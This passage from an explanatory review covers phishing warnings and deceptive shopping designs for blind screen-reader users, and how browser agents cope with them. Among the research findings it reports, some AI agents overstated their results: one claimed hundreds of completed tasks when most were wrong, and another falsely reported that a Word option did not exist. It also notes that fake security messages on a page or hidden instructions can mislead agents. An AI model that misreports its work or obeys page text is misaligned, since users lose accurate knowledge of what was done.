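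The Gmail and Outlook users had similar complaints. The phishing warning mentioned stealing personal information, and some wondered who was stealing it. Long, complicated sentences made the key words hard to pick out, and people paid less attention after the first warning. They asked Sharevski and Zeidieh for one short sentence saying that Gmail had marked the email as phishing, with the reasons available by pressing Tab. They also suggested a risk level and a brief sound before and after the text.

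### Warnings that interrupt

Yu and colleagues had already built something like this with the help of five screen-reader users. When someone opened a suspicious email, a bell rang and a voice told them to press Control and 1 for details. Pressing them covered the email with the warning, which used Gmail's own wording.

Nine of the 11 people who started with this design noticed and opened all four warnings. The other two heard the new warning but did not press the keys, one for fear of doing something wrong on the researchers' computer. None of the nine people who started with Gmail's design noticed all four warnings. If the designs were equally noticeable, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 3,000 tries. Both groups knew in advance that some emails might carry warnings, so people reading their own email would probably notice fewer.

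However, Yu and colleagues found no significant improvement in how well people identified phishing. They report that 44% of participants caught all three phishing emails with Gmail's design, and 64% did after switching to the new one. But only nine people switched in that direction, and 64% isn't a possible result for nine people. It matches seven out of 11, so the figure probably comes from the people who started with the new design. If so, the two percentages come from different small groups and don't show that anyone changed their mind, although the paper describes several people who did.

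Five of the 20 participants noticed a warning on a phishing email but still judged it genuine. Some relied on the content or a familiar-looking sender, and others misunderstood the warning. A false warning on a genuine email also did some harm. Three of the nine people who opened that email in the new design rejected it.

Participants liked the bell more than the full-page warning. Eighteen of the 20 wanted a sound, but only two chose the sound with a full-page warning as their favourite combination. One person felt covering the email took away too much control.

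A telephone warning can interrupt more completely, because the listener has to hear it before the caller's message. In *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings*, Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues (2024) made fake scam calls to 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people, some of whom heard a warning first. Only two people pressed 1 as the scam demanded, and both had heard a warning. One had trouble with a screen reader, and the other wanted to waste the scammer's time. Since nobody in the group without a warning pressed 1, the experiment could not show that warnings reduce the danger. The title's claim that people heed them rests mainly on what participants said afterwards.

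### Would a warning reach an agent?

A text-reading agent receives a page in one message, so it can't skip a warning by pressing the wrong key. But its software might remove the warning before the agent reads the page. For *Morae*, a study of blind and low-vision people using browser agents, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted an open-source agent called TaxyAI. To save space, TaxyAI deletes page elements that a user cannot operate. The agent could therefore miss a plain-text warning with no link, much as Gmail users did when they jumped between links. Peng and colleagues added a screenshot to the agent's input, which might restore the warning.

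Other warnings are not part of the page. A model that receives no sound would miss a warning bell. An agent that collects email through a direct connection to the email service may receive the message without the warning banner that Gmail displays around it.

If the warning does arrive, the agent still has to give it more weight than the page's text. A scammer can write "This site has passed a security check" on a page, and an agent may receive that sentence in the same form as a real warning. People face fake warnings too, but developers can defend an agent more strongly by sending security messages separately from the page, telling the model which source to trust, and preventing the page from writing to that source.

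Trusting a warning may not be enough to protect an agent. Even Ersoy and colleagues' most specific warnings often failed, much as some of Yu and colleagues' participants noticed a warning and trusted the email anyway. Zhang and colleagues' click-blocking model worked much better. The software would not carry out a blocked action, so the agent did not have to heed a warning.

That kind of interruption suits agents better than people. A person who closes too many warnings may stop reading them, but an agent that starts each task afresh doesn't carry that habit from one task to the next. If the software keeps blocking an agent by mistake, though, the agent can't finish a legitimate purchase.

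### Supplying the missing information

Some tools leave the decision to the user but make it easier to check a site. Kaushik, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *GuardLens*, built a browser extension that gathers seven facts about a website in one list:

- whether the connection is encrypted;
- who owns the site, according to its security certificate;
- its domain name;
- whether it appears in the top five Google results for its own title;
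- when someone registered the domain;
- how many of its links lead to other sites;
- whether its images seem unsuitable for a workplace.

Each item comes with a short explanation and advice. The explanation for age, for instance, is that most phishing sites are less than two years old.

In the main study, 19 people with visual impairments judged popular sites, little-known sites and fakes, with and without the extension. The extension helped them recognise the fakes and the genuine popular sites, but made them more worried about genuine little-known sites. The facts it shows make this worry likely, because a legitimate shop that is new or obscure can have a young domain and a poor search ranking.

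Kaushik and colleagues' participants found encryption one of the most useful facts about a site, although the researchers cite evidence that phishing sites increasingly use it. Domain age and search ranking are better evidence of whether a site is legitimate, and might have exposed the fake charity site that Napoli and colleagues had recently set up at ccnib.ca. Displaying the domain name alone would not have helped someone whose screen reader pronounced it just like cnib.ca.

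An agent's software could look up the same facts and add them to the model's input. The parallel is fairly close, because most of these facts come from outside the page, where a scammer has less control over them. An agent could also check them on every visit, which a person might find tedious. But it might become too suspicious of small shops, as the human participants did. The facts would also do little against deceptive patterns on genuine sites, since a famous shop that adds an unrequested warranty to the basket would pass nearly every check. The agent experiments by Ersoy, Cuvin and Zhang and their colleagues tested instructions, warnings and blocked clicks, so they don't show whether agents would make good use of background facts about a site.

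On a genuine shop's site, it is more useful to know what has just changed on the page. Kanchi and colleagues' *CORAL* is a browser extension that uses AI models to describe such changes through the user's screen reader. Eight screen-reader users tried it on mock shopping tasks and reported spending less time and effort checking whether their actions had worked. Some descriptions were incomplete, and badly timed speech was distracting. Several participants learned to ignore a message and replay it when they were ready. Kanchi and colleagues did not test the extension on deceptive pages, but in the headphones checkout such a tool could announce that the free-delivery panel had opened.

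Software could give an agent a similar report after every action, for example "basket total changed from £40.00 to £46.99". It could calculate this directly from the page, without a model to describe it. A detector of disguised advertisements, such as the one built for blind users in 2023, could add a note beside each suspicious link. The agent would still have to act on the information. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, an agent noticed an extra item and paid for it anyway.

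### Rewriting the page

Software could change a manipulative page instead of warning about it. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct* (2025), Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the code of 26 small web designs, 22 deceptive and four fair, with the instruction "Make that less manipulative". They then gave the model its own answer and asked again, for ten rounds in all, and repeated this process five times for each design. A second version of the test began with a longer prompt containing 12 extra rules, such as not changing any numbers. The two versions produced 2,600 redesigns in total (26 × 10 × 5 × 2).

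The third round gave the best results. Later rounds brought little improvement and introduced new faults.

| Deceptive designs after three rounds | Short prompt | Prompt with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Little change, or slightly worse | 15% | 6% |
| Page broken, facts invented or essential information changed | 16% | 3% |

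Each column covers 110 pages, so the 3% is about three pages. The rules also protected fair designs. By the third round, the model had made more than half of them worse with the short prompt, but only one of 20 with the rules.

These figures probably overstate how well the longer prompt works. The researchers wrote its rules after seeing what went wrong with the short prompt, and then tested it on the same designs. Two of them had to agree on the ratings for the short prompt, but only one person rated the results of the longer one. No users tried the redesigned pages, and the tests on real websites were preliminary: the researchers copied code in and out by hand. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

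Some of the model's repairs, such as making two buttons the same colour, would not help screen-reader users, but others would help them a great deal. In one design, information about a subscription appeared only after the user ticked a box, and the model moved it to where everyone would find it. Some of the model's errors would be particularly risky for screen-reader users. It reversed the meaning of one confusingly worded question and did not correct the mistake in any of the ten rounds. It also sometimes added a promise that customers could cancel at any time, and someone who hears only the rewritten page could not easily discover that the shop never made that promise.

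For an agent, the equivalent is a filter that rewrites each page before the agent reads it. A filter could label the close button in the headphones checkout and put the £7.99 monthly charge next to "Accept offer". An agent that reads only the accessibility tree would benefit from both changes, though not from new colours. But the filter is itself a language model reading an untrusted page, so a hidden instruction could mislead it before the agent starts.

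Schäfer and colleagues also left out obstruction, forced action and most forms of sneaking, because changing the page on the user's device often can't remove them. If a shop's server requires six confirmations, changing the first screen will not reduce that number. Changing the page would therefore help least against obstruction, the type of pattern that agents handled worst.

### When a blind person hands the task to an agent

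For a short paper called *Leveraging Digital Accessibility Using Generative AI*, Schäfer, Sahabi and colleagues interviewed 13 regular screen-reader users and surveyed 19 blind and low-vision people. Participants wanted AI to supplement their existing tools, not replace them, by supplying missing descriptions, summarising the screen and completing actions for them.

Agents can already save a lot of effort. Peng and colleagues had four blind and low-vision people use one for a week on tasks they chose, such as shopping and booking travel. In a follow-up comparison, participants completed 40% of tasks with the agent and 25% with a screen reader alone. They took 42 seconds per task with the agent, compared with 217 with the screen reader alone.

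The trouble was that the agent's reports were unreliable. It said it had completed 484 tasks, but Peng and colleagues judged only 189 of those (39%) to be correct:

| Tasks the agent reported as complete | Number |
|---|---|
| Correct | 189 |
| The agent made a clear mistake | 113 |
| The request left out something important, such as a travel date | 107 |
| Several options fitted the request and the agent picked one | 75 |

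This is a strict standard, since an arbitrary choice between two equally cheap products counts as wrong. But even without the last two rows, the agent was right in only 189 of 302 cases, or 63%.

One participant asked for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water. Several flavours shared the lowest price, some with better ratings, and the agent chose one without mentioning the others. Interviews showed that participants had been unaware of the alternatives in nearly all such cases (95%, a rough figure because each participant discussed only a few tasks). A sighted person watching the screen might have noticed the other flavours. The agent's written history listed its steps but seldom made clear whether they had worked.

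The study did not look for deceptive patterns, but the same gap in knowledge would help a manipulative shop. The shop could put a sponsored product first, and the agent might choose it. The user, who never encounters the page, would hear that the agent had bought the water and have no reason to suspect that an advertisement had influenced the choice.

Kodandaram and colleagues saw a related problem in their three-week study of desktop work. An agent reported that Microsoft Word had no option for custom margins, when in fact the agent had failed to find the option. In another case, an agent set up a PDF export but never pressed the final "Save" button. Some participants kept banking, passwords and personal documents away from the agent. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

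Peng and colleagues built an agent, Morae, to do this. At each step it asks itself whether several options fit the request or whether some detail is missing. If so, it collects enough information for the user to decide, then pauses and presents the options in a form that works with a screen reader. They compared it with OpenAI's Operator on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause:

| Measure | Morae | Operator |
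|---|---|---|
| Asked at the right step, when a question was needed | 65.6% | 50.8% |
| Finished without pausing, when no question was needed | 44.8% | 55.5% |
| Overall success | 55.2% | 53.1% |

Morae's overall lead was small because it was better at asking the user but worse at continuing the task. In a separate test with ten blind and low-vision people, it helped them complete more tasks and choose options closer to their preferences than Operator or the original TaxyAI did. Both agents ran on models from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may be better at balancing asking with continuing.

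Asking the user for confirmation protects them only if the question includes the relevant facts. Suppose a blind shopper asks an agent to buy the £40 headphones, and the agent overlooks the pre-selected protection plan. If the agent asks "Shall I pay now?", the shopper has no reason to refuse. "Shall I pay £46.99, including a £6.99 protection plan?" would reveal the problem, but the agent can ask that only if it has noticed the plan.

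Asking the agent to check its work has the same limitation. If its software left the word "checked" out of the page description, the agent may mistakenly confirm that it bought only the headphones. The shopper needs a source that doesn't depend on that description. Morae lets users ask a different model to examine the screen after the task. Blind people have started making similar checks themselves. *Say It My Way* (2026), a study of AI systems that answer spoken questions about images, found that participants often compared one tool's description with another's, though some newcomers trusted the system from the start.

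Checking with a second tool helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If each tool misses an unwanted charge 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both work from the same incomplete text, both could still miss it 20% of the time.

The shopper can also open the shop's confirmation email with a screen reader and listen for the total. That figure comes from the shop, not the agent, and £46.99 is easy to hear. But the shop has already taken the money by then, so the shopper has to cancel the plan.
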